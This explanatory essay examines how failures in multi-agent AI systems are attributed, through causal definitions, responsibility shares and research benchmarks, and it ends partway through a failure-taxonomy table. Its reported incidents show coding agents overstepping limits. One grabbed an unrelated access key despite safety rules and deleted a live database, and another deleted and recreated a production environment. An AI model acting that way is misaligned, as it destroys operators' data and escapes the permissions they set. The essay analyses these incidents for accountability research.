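# Why the cause of a failure in a complex AI system is often impossible to pin down, and who answers for it

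## What does it mean to attribute a failure, and why do people need to?

Failure attribution means finding out which part of a system produced a bad result, and when. Programmers call their version of it debugging. It has become harder since companies began building products around large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to write text, code and commands in response to input. An AI *agent* is a language model that works in steps. It uses tools such as a search engine or a database, reads the results and chooses its next step, alone or with other agents. When an agent gives wrong advice or deletes the wrong files, the fault may lie in the model, the data it read, the permissions somebody gave it, or some combination that no single organisation can fully see.

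### The parts of a system and who controls them

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a parental-leave assistant that explains a company's leave policy to an employee, works out her entitlement, suggests a plan and files the request. Suppose the company bought this assistant from a software vendor, the vendor built it on another firm's model, and a human resources officer has to approve each request. A *component* is any part of this arrangement whose behaviour can contribute to a failure, including the officer. The table below adapts the lists of parts and suppliers in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology.

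| Component | In the leave assistant | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the question, plans the steps, writes the answer | The model's developer |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the assistant's role and limits | The vendor, with additions by the employer |
| Retrieved documents | The leave policy and the employee's record | The employer |
| Tools | An eligibility calculator; the link to the leave-request system | Tool suppliers, with permissions set by the employer |
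| Other agents | A second agent that checks the first one's figures | The vendor or a third company |
| Serving hardware and software | The computers that run the model and the programs that route requests to it | A cloud or platform provider |
| Human approver | The officer who signs off the request | The employer |

In practice, one company may fill several of these roles, and the question of control comes up again inside the employer. An IBM consultant told Aquino that a firm has to decide in advance whether human resources, IT, compliance or the owner of the process is responsible for a wrong answer.

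People mostly suspect the model when an AI system fails, but Vardhan (2026) argues in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* that the trouble usually starts elsewhere, in data pipelines, in the rules that choose between model versions, or in overloaded servers. He gives no counts, so "most" is an opinion, but the mechanisms are familiar to engineers. If somebody renames a column in the staff database, the assistant may lose the start date it needs to calculate eligibility, even though the model works as its developer intended.

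In a case from April 2026, different companies again owned different parts of the system. PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. According to Aquino, who interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was working in a test copy of the service when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. This took nine seconds. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

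Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The key had the broadest permissions Railway offers. The API the agent called deleted volumes immediately, whereas deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane had created the key only to manage web domains, and he says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that Railway never warned him what else it could do. Abdelwahab partly concedes this, writing that a narrower key was available but that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. The extent of the damage was also unclear at first. Crane reported that the backups were gone too, but Railway later recovered the data and explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

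### Failure, incident, trace, attribution

In the technical literature, a *failure* is a run whose end result an evaluator judges to be wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with several agents, expresses this as a function Z, which equals 1 when a run ends in an anomalous state. Deciding whether Z equals 1 takes a good deal of judgement. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that one question can have many acceptable answers, and that what is acceptable can depend on who asked. A plan for twelve weeks of unbroken leave is fine for one employee but a failure for another who wanted to come back part-time.

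An *incident* is an event in which an AI system is involved and people, property or the environment suffer harm, or nearly do. A wrong leave figure that nobody relies on is a failure but not an incident. This broad usage is close to that of the AI Incident Database, a public archive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they vary. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while California's law SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm follows. The OECD and EU definitions also require that an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly, so someone has to make a causal finding before the event counts as an incident, whereas the database requires only that a system be "implicated".

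A *trace*, which many researchers call a trajectory, is the step-by-step record of one run. For each step, Huo and colleagues expect it to hold the agent's written reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the action it took, and what came back from the environment. Qi and colleagues reduce this to a sequence of pairs,

τ = ((i₀, u₀), (i₁, u₁), …, (i_H, u_H)),

where i is the agent active at a given step, u is what it did, and H is the last step. *Failure attribution* means naming the component and the step responsible for a failure. In the survey's formal version, a method f takes the configuration of the system Ω, the trace τ and the user's request q, and returns an agent I and a step t:

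f(Ω, τ, q) = (I, t) whenever Z(τ) = 1.

When Z is 0, there is nothing to attribute. The formula is narrower than the everyday idea of attribution because its answer is always one agent at one step. It can't attribute a failure to an access key that grants too much access, or to a tired approver, unless someone has modelled them as agents. Qi and colleagues say that the formula extends to several agents and steps, but that most existing methods still assume one cause with one effect.

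### Why a crashed program is easier

Although some failures in AI systems are difficult to attribute, many are easy. If a server crashes, monitoring software records the machine and the time. If an administrator revokes a password, the next request returns an error showing that access was refused. Even a large outage can have a cause that is easy to state. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage at its cloud business that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and other services in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

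Two features of ordinary software help programmers trace a failure. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so a programmer can repeat the failure at will. And when a program reaches an operation it cannot carry out, it usually stops and prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the line each had reached. The faulty line is often one of those listed or close to one.

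An agent can finish its run without any error message and still return a polite, well-formatted answer that is false. Huo and colleagues describe how a bad decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, when many later decisions already depend on it. Rerunning the agent may not reveal the cause, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. If the second run succeeds, the developer may be unable to tell whether the first failed because of a defect, an unlucky random choice or a temporary condition in the environment.

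AI systems and ordinary programs differ here only in degree. Ordinary programs also return wrong results without an error message, and programmers have long put up with "flaky" tests that pass one day and fail the next on unchanged code. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those were presumably ordinary software faults that no monitor was set up to catch. Still, a programmer with a stack trace has somewhere to start, unlike one looking at fifty steps that all appear to have succeeded.

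### Repair, learning, and answering for the harm

People attribute failures so they can get a system working again, do better next time, and decide who must explain, pay or be punished. One inquiry often has to serve all these purposes, although they require different strengths of evidence.

To repair a system, an engineer needs a change that works, and she can test one without knowing everything that happened. Railway made every deletion through its interface reversible for 48 hours and also delayed the deletion of backups. Both changes protect the next customer regardless of why the agent went looking for a key, which Railway had little way of knowing. A wrong guess at this stage usually means another attempt, but the guess must be specific enough to act on. Huo and colleagues observe that when an agent retries a task, a vague diagnosis gives it too little to improve on, while one too specific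 to the case may not help with related failures.

Learning from a failure takes more evidence, because the lesson has to apply to future runs. A single deletion cannot show whether keys with too much access are a common hazard or this case was bad luck. That takes many cases recorded in a comparable way, although each can be uncertain. One classification scheme used at the AI Incident Database lets annotators mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". Inconsistent records do more damage than uncertain ones. Sidhu and colleagues find that regulators and databases define, classify and report incidents so differently that analysts struggle to compare them. False lessons can also spread, because some agents store conclusions from past runs for later use. Huo and colleagues warn that bad conclusions bring noise and contradiction into later work.

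Deciding who answers for a failure requires evidence about that particular event and party, and the evidence has to hold up if the party disputes it. If missing confirmation steps often contribute to accidental deletions, that is a good reason to add such steps everywhere. But it is a weak reason to make Railway pay for what happened that day in April, unless the missing step made a difference then and Railway should have provided it. How much proof is needed depends on the consequences of the finding. An organisation can owe an explanation and a remedy simply because of its role. IMDA, for example, treats those who deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, as accountable for what the agents do, without requiring proof of who caused what. Damages or punishment generally require more proof.

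An interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how these purposes can differ. TechTarget relays a Financial Times report in which an anonymous source said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring access controls, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Both accounts can be true, since a person may have given the agent too much access and the agent may have used it badly. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in which of these is called the cause. The repair did not depend on the answer, because Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which guards against mistakes by both engineers and agents.

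### Four senses of "intractable"

"Nobody can say what caused it" may refer to any of four problems, which have different remedies: the question has no single correct answer, the evidence does not settle it, settling it would take too many resources, or the people who need the evidence cannot get it.

People can agree on everything that happened in a run and still attribute its failure to different steps, because they use different rules. Suppose the leave assistant retrieves last year's policy at step 3, and the checking agent approves the resulting wrong figure at step 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step a decisive error if correcting it would have rescued the run. Both steps qualify, but the paper follows a convention of picking the earliest, so it attributes the failure to the retrieval step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*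 (2026) considers a run recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching the mistake, so it attributes the failure to the checker that let the mistake through. Whether either step deserves to be called *the* cause is a question for theories of causation.

Experts also disagree when they have no rule to follow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened annotators marked every step of 289 recorded runs and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement may be error, which three people are too few to rule out. But the paper also points to a more legitimate source of disagreement. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so only the first counts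 starting with code as a mistake. More evidence about the run would not resolve this disagreement, though an agreed standard of correct conduct might.

Underdetermination is different, because there is a fact about what caused the failure, but the records fit more than one explanation. Railway's interface received a properly authenticated request and handled it as it would one from an automated deployment script. The test volume and the live volume had the same name. The request would look the same whether the agent confused the two or never considered the difference. Abdelwahab writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. That may well be right, but no one can confirm it from the request alone. The remedy is better recording, which has to be in place before the failure.

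Cost is a more ordinary obstacle, and probably the most common. A long run can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Huo and colleagues note that most of these tokens have no bearing on any given failure. Qi and colleagues call manual searching at that length inefficient and unscalable. Nobody will pay an engineer for two days to explain why a leave estimate was off by one day, but investigators looking into a death might reasonably spend months on a trace of the same length. Whether an analysis is too expensive therefore depends on the stakes as much as on the technique, and cheaper methods would change the answer.

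Finally, whoever holds the evidence may be unwilling or not allowed to share it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators are likely to need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. For the leave assistant, the employer would hold the approval record, the vendor the instructions, the developer the model and the cloud provider the server logs. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor sees every sign of harm. A company may have good reason to refuse a request, since logs can contain users' private data. IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls. Where these are missing, it advises them to restrict what an agent may do or look for another product. A customer with bargaining power can get such features written into a contract, but an injured outsider has no contract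 to rely on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls on governments to require companies to keep key incident data and share it. The requirement to keep data is necessary because a company cannot disclose a log it has already deleted.

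## What makes one component "the cause"?

Even with complete records, an investigator has to decide which event caused the failure. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of *actual causation*. A finding about a single failed run is a claim of actual causation, like "his smoking caused his cancer", rather than of general causation, like "smoking causes cancer". *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes the definition of general causation as mainly accepted and that of actual causation as "still under debate".

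### The but-for test

Suppose an online shop lets AI agents handle refunds. It used to accept returns for 90 days after purchase but now accepts them for only 30. A customer asks for her money back after 60 days. Two lookup agents, R1 and R2, each search their own copy of the shop's policy, and the system proposes a refund if either copy allows one. A checking agent, C, is supposed to reject any proposal based on an out-of-date policy. A human employee, H, gives the final approval. The shop wrongly pays the refund.

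Write R1 = 1 if the first source supplied the old policy and R1 = 0 if it supplied the current one, and likewise for R2. Let C = 1 if the checker lets an out-of-date policy through, and H = 1 if the employee approves. The wrong payment, P, then follows a simple rule:

P = (R1 or R2) and C and H.

Lawyers commonly begin with the *but-for test*, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Suppose R1 held the old policy and R2 the current one. If R1 had been up to date, neither copy would have allowed the refund. If the checker had rejected the proposal, or the employee had refused it, the shop would have kept its money. So R1, C and H each count as a cause under this test.

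Even this easy case has three causes, and the test offers no way to choose among them. The customer's request is another, since the shop would not have paid without it. Few people would call it a cause, presumably because customers ask for refunds all the time. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses extensions that consider how normal an imagined situation is, which can screen out some background events. But normality is a matter of judgement too. In a shop where staff approve hundreds of refunds a day without reading them, H's approval may also look like background.

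Now suppose both copies are out of date. Correcting only R1 changes nothing, because R2 still allows the refund, and the same is true in reverse. Neither source passes the but-for test, although the shop would not have paid if both had been current. This is called *overdetermination*, where two or more faults are each enough to produce the failure (here, given that C and H also fail). C and H still pass the test, so an investigator who relied on it alone would conclude that the checker and the employee caused the loss and the sources had no part in it.

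An engineer who looks for the cause by repairing one fault at a time will have the same problem. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated 545 payment cases that lost money for known reasons. In 70 of them, Sharma had planted two faulty message deliveries, each enough to cause the loss on its own. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in none of the 70, because the other faulty message still caused the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss identified the cause in all 70. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so Sharma could rerun each case exactly. Even this search would miss the sources in the refund case, because repairing C alone stops the payment and the search would end before trying R1 and R2 together.

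A small change to the system produces *preemption*, in which one fault leads to the failure before another can. Suppose the system opens R1 first and turns to R2 only if R1 does not allow the refund. Both copies are out of date, so the system finds the old policy in R1 and never opens R2. R1 again fails the but-for test, because if it had been up to date, the system would have found the old policy in R2 and made the same payment. But R1 supplied the policy that led to the payment and R2 supplied nothing, so it seems wrong to treat them alike. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have, and most people would call Suzy's throw the cause. An engineer has less reason to care about the difference, because a shop that updated only R1 would make the same mistake the next day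 from R2.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl define a cause using a modified but-for test. They describe a situation by variables, such as R1 and C, and equations, such as the one for P above. An investigator may hold some variables fixed while she asks what would have happened without the suspected cause. In the preemption case, she holds fixed the fact that the system never used R2 and imagines R1 with the current policy. Then no source allows the refund and the shop does not pay, so R1 is a cause. R2 is not a cause, because as long as R1 is out of date, the shop pays no matter what R2 contains.

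Halpern and Pearl published a first version in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. The 2015 version is the simplest. Let M be the model (the variables and equations), u the background circumstances, and φ the outcome. Let X be one variable or several, and x their actual values. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
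- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are different values x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w would have prevented φ. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

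To handle preemption, the model needs variables that record which source the system used. Let U1 = R1, let U2 = 1 only if R2 is out of date and U1 = 0, and let P = (U1 or U2) and C and H. U2 = 0 in the actual run. Holding U2 at 0 and changing R1 to 0 prevents the payment, so R1 satisfies AC2.

The three versions differ on overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions let the investigator, within limits, give other variables values they never had. If she supposes that R2 was current, R1 makes the difference, so each source counts as a cause. The 2015 version lets her hold variables only at their actual values. Changing R1 alone then wouldn't prevent the payment, but changing R1 and R2 together would, so the pair is a cause and each source is only "part of" one. Halpern suggests that these parts often match what people ordinarily call causes.

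Halpern tightened the rule because the looser versions gave strange results. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots a prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading of B's gun is a cause of the prisoner's death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 revision dealt with this case, but critics then found others. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best he can hope for is to show that one is useful.

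Legal scholars have worked on the same cases. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the structural approach with Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. R1, C and H were together sufficient for the payment, but C and H alone were not, so R1 counts as a cause. R2 counts by the same reasoning.

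A larger difficulty is that every one of these verdicts depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl accept this and claim only that one event causes another in a particular model and context. Halpern's 2015 paper shows that the choice of model can change the verdict, using a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. The same can happen with the refund, in the version where the system reads both sources. Add a variable B that equals 1 only when R2 is out of date and R1 is not, and let P = (R1 or B) and C and H. This equation predicts the same payments as the original. But B was 0 in the actual run, so the investigator can hold it there. R1 then becomes a cause on its own, and R2 is no longer even part of one. Halpern regards this as a feature, because putting B in the model signals an interest in whether R1 in particular was involved. It is a problem in a dispute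 between two suppliers, because the owner of R2 would want B in the model, while the owner of R1 would want a variable that equals 1 only when R1 is out of date and R2 is not.

Leaving a possible cause out of the model matters even more. Sharma also tested a method that could alter an agent's steps but not the messages the agent received. In every case where faulty messages had caused the loss, the method attributed it to the agent, for a total of $114,383.40. Better data would not have helped, because the method had no variable for messages. An investigator has the same problem when a trace lists only agents and their actions but the fault is in a document or a server.

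### Degrees and shares

Under all these definitions, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to distinguish between a voter in an 11–0 election and one in a 6–5 election. They define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this cause makes the difference. In the 6–5 election, each vote for the winner already decides the result, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. According to Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, psychological experiments suggest that people allocate responsibility in roughly this way.

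When the system reads two out-of-date sources, C and H each have degree 1, because changing either of them stops the payment. Each source has degree 1/2, because changing it would stop the payment only if the other source were already current. These degrees measure how close each component was to deciding the outcome alone. They add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on the model. In the preemption case, R1 has degree 1 if the investigator may suppose that R1 was current and the system still ignored R2. That is a strange supposition, since the system would normally have opened R2 at that point. If she rules it out, R1's degree drops to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern report the same two values for Suzy.

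They also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, given what she believed. Suppose H thought there was a 10% chance that the proposal rested on an old policy. Her approval would decide the outcome if it did and do no harm otherwise, so her degree of blame is 0.1, although her degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. A lawyer arguing against her would insist on calculating blame from the beliefs she ought to have had, which the definition also allows.

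Anyone who has to divide a bill needs numbers that add up to the whole. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Start with a run in which every fault has been repaired. Bring the faults back one at a time, in some order, and note which one tips the outcome from a correct refusal to a wrong payment. Then repeat this for every possible order. A fault's share is the fraction of orders in which it tips the outcome. If N is the set of n faults, and v(S) is 1 when the faults in S are enough for the payment and 0 otherwise, the share of fault i is

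φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum running over all sets S of faults that leave out i.

With one out-of-date source, the payment requires R1, C and H together, so whichever comes last tips the outcome. Each comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. With two out-of-date sources, there are 24 orders. R1 tips the outcome only in the 2 orders where it comes third, after C and H, so its share is 1/12. R2 has the same share. C tips the outcome in the 6 orders where it comes last and in 4 more where it comes third, after H and one source. Its share is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and H has the same share.

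Researchers have started to use Shapley values on AI agents. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses them to divide responsibility within a failed run, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them for steps whose effects interact. One advantage is that they account for every combination of faults. By contrast, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest combination a participant belongs to. If participants 1 and 3 could change an outcome together, and so could 2 and 3, all three have degree 1/2, even though participant 3 is in both pairs.

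Shapley shares may be less fair than they look. When the second source goes out of date, the combined share of the sources falls from 1/3 to 1/6. With ten out-of-date copies it would fall to 1/66. This is correct arithmetic, since each bad copy matters less when there are more of them, but it means a supplier who neglected ten documents would owe far less than one who neglected only one. The shares also depend on how the investigator groups the components. If one supplier owns both R1 and R2 and the investigator treats them as a single component, that component gets 1/3 again.

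### How hard the computation is

AC2 can make actual causes hard to find because it lets the investigator hold any set of other variables fixed. The refund case has few enough sets to try by hand, but with 40 variables there are about a trillion. Computer scientists have determined exactly how hard the problem can get by placing it in known classes of problems. For a problem in *NP*, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take very long. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains problems that appear to be harder, of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

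| Version of the definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this combination of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has only two values | Does not arise, because causes are always single events |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The D classes appear because a combination of events has to pass two checks. AC2 requires that a suitable W exist, and AC3 requires that no smaller cause exist. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, refer to their earlier proofs for the 2001 definition. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the results for the 2005 definition, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 definition. Later papers often shorten these results to "NP-complete", as Reyd and colleagues do. That label is exact for single events under the 2015 definition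 but understates the difficulty of some other versions.

If computer scientists are right about NP, these results mean that no program can answer every such question quickly, but they don't show that typical questions are hard. The proofs encode difficult logic puzzles as causal models, which look nothing like a model of a refund procedure. Eiter and Lukasiewicz identify families of models in which the question is easy, such as those where the influences form a tree with limited branching, and show how to remove irrelevant variables beforehand. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) translates the 2015 definition into a form that standard logic-solving software can handle. Its method checked suspected causes in models with more than 4,000 variables in under five seconds, while trying every possibility had worked only for models with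 fewer than 30.

That speed requires every variable to have just two values, the model to have no feedback loops, and the investigator to know all the equations. The refund example was designed to meet these conditions. But a real checking agent built on a language model returns text, partly at random, and nobody can write down its equation. Reyd and colleagues knew of no practical earlier method for finding these causes when variables have many values or behave randomly. Their own algorithms find approximate answers, but need a way to test altered runs, such as a simulator, and a hand-made rule for guiding the search. Investigators seldom know what C would have done if R1 had been current, and this is probably what holds them back, rather than the worst-case results. With ten components and known equations, a laptop could try every combination.

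### Two definitions from research on AI agents

Researchers who test how well AI judges find the cause of a failure need an answer key, and most of them want one answer per run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave an influential formal definition of the decisive error for their Who&When dataset, a collection of 184 annotated failures. Take a failed run τ and a mistake by agent i at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. With Z = 1 for failure, as before, the mistake is decisive if

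Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If there are several decisive errors, the answer is the earliest.

Suppose R1 supplies its old policy at step 1 and R2 does the same at step 2. C passes the proposal at step 3, and H approves it at step 4. Under this definition, correcting R1 makes the run succeed because adjusting the later steps also corrects R2. R1's error at step 1 is therefore the decisive one, even though R1 fails the but-for test because that test leaves R2's error uncorrected.

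All four steps are decisive errors on this definition, so only the rule about choosing the earliest determines which one is blamed. Taken literally, that rule comes close to blaming the first mistake in the run, however minor, since almost any run would succeed if every step from there on were correct. But Zhang and colleagues say that the people who labelled the dataset had to select the most severe mistakes, and that judgements of severity can be subjective.

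*Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents a later dataset, TraceElephant, which uses a different rule. The failure belongs to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure.

C can still reject the proposal after steps 1 and 2 of the refund, and H can still refuse after step 3. Only H's approval at step 4 makes the payment inevitable, so H is responsible. If H had no power to refuse, or if her job did not include checking the policy, C would be responsible at step 3. Either way, TraceElephant's rule and Who&When's give different culprits for the same run.

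TraceElephant's rule has its own problem, the word "feasible". Because a language model's output is partly random, a later agent could nearly always happen to notice the mistake. If every such possibility counts as feasible, failure becomes inevitable only when the money leaves the account, or later still if the bank can recall it. Asking whose job it was to catch the error, as the paper does, avoids this problem, but only if somebody clearly assigned that job before anything went wrong.

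| Test, applied to two out-of-date sources that the system reads together | R1 | R2 | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | yes | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Who&When | culprit | – | – | – |
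| TraceElephant | – | – | culprit if H could not refuse | culprit if H could refuse |

*DeFA* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate, for each suspected error, whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued from a corrected version of that step. When several errors qualify, the model selects one based on how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence is. In one example, errors at steps 12, 16 and 19 form a chain, and the method selects step 16. For the refund, this method would probably rule out both sources, since correcting either one leaves the other in place, and then choose between C and H.

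### What a convention can settle

Researchers can solve part of this problem by stating their convention. Once everyone knows that "decisive error" means the earliest one, two analysts with the same trace should usually give the same answer, and a developer can compare one month's results with the next. Other fields rely on stipulated definitions like this without much trouble. But consistency alone is no reason to act on the answers, because whether they are worth acting on depends on what they are for.

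*DCFA* (2026) defends choosing the earliest decisive error on these grounds, calling it the most actionable point for repair. It often is, because an agent that misreads the task at the start can spoil fifty later steps, and fixing those one by one would waste time. With one out-of-date source, updating R1 prevents the wrong payment and any other mistake that copy might have caused, but if a second source is also out of date, updating R1 alone prevents nothing. Repairing C would stop wrong payments based on either copy, or on any copy that goes out of date in future, but it would not stop the agents from quoting the old policy to customers in conversations that don't pass through C. The best repair therefore depends on facts about the system beyond the order of the steps.

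TraceElephant's rule suits a manager who wants to know whether her safeguards worked, but it is a poor guide to where mistakes come from because it skips every error that a later step could have caught. Adding three more checkers after C would move the blame further from the sources of the mistakes without making the policy copies any more accurate.

Some researchers do not require a single cause. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows its model to name several agents if there is reasonably strong evidence that each contributed. It excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions added to the failure. The annotators in a study by In and colleagues often disagreed about which step had failed. The researchers ask for a set of steps, each with a reason, and rank the steps by the fraction of annotators who marked them, so that a developer knows where to start. Naming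 several causes better fits a case like the refund, where four components were at fault. This approach still requires a convention, because ranking by agreement is also a choice. Annotators may agree most readily about the mistakes that are easiest to see, which need not be the ones most worth fixing.

Choosing a rule for naming the cause needs more justification when the consequences are more serious. Mislabelling a run in a dataset does little harm, so researchers can reasonably choose a rule because it is simple to apply. An employer who disciplined H on the basis of TraceElephant's rule would need a separate argument for why the last person able to refuse should answer for two neglected documents and a faulty checker.

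## Why do faults show up far from where they began?

Investigators can apply a rule for choosing among several faults only after they have found those faults. They usually start from a bad final result, and the fault behind it may lie several steps earlier, in a component that seemed to work.

### How a wrong result travels

Suppose the shop with the refund agents asks another team of agents how much to budget for returns next year. The first agent exports last year's orders from the database, but the export stops at 10,000 rows and covers only January to July. The agent counts 1,200 returns in the file and writes that the shop had 1,200 returns last year. The second agent multiplies this by an average cost of $40 and gets $48,000. The third recommends a budget of $50,000 and suggests moving someone out of the returns department. The owner notices a problem the following August, when the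 money runs out.

The mistake became hard to find once the first agent had put it into a sentence. Anyone who opened the file could see that the orders stopped in July, but the second agent received only the sentence and treated it as fact. Every later calculation was correct, so someone checking the third agent's work would find sound arithmetic and a sensible margin. To find the mistake, they would have to go back two agents and open the file.

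Real systems also fail this way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. Someone reading only the end of that discussion would see agreement, which is normally a good sign.

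A later component may correct an error or not use it, so a fault can sit in a system for months and cause only occasional failures. These failures often trigger no alarm. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems with several agents, classes 75.17% of the failures it recorded as silent, though the share will vary with the task. In a silent failure, the answer looks plausible until a person inspects it.

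### Faults between two components

Sometimes the fault lies in what one component passes to another, and neither looks defective on its own. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which one agent had access to a service's login rules, including the kind of username required, but did not pass them on to the supervising agent. The supervising agent kept supplying the wrong kind of username and never asked why the login failed, although one more message from either agent could have prevented the failure.

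Formatting errors cause a cruder version of the same problem. The system AgentVerse begins by asking a language model to list the agents it needs, in a fixed format that a program can read. If the format is wrong, the run ends without an answer, however good the list was. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse with a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and attributed about 22% of its errors on one set of science questions to formatting, and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. These figures are not typical, because the paper chose this combination for its unusually poor results. But they show that a test score can be misleading, since more than half of the apparent failures at mathematics were formatting errors. An engineer could fix this by using a model that follows the format or by writing a program that tolerates small deviations. Whether the model or the program was at fault depends on what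 each was supposed to do.

Testing components one at a time will not find faults that arise from how they interact. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier safety research on accidents that arise from interactions among controllers even though every component works as designed, and concludes that somebody also has to check the system as a whole.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

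Cemri and colleagues developed a classification called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to try to measure how often different kinds of failure occur. Six expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and noted what went wrong. They compared their labels, discussed the differences and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

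| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps it has already done | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination (32.3%) | Acts differently from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
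| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
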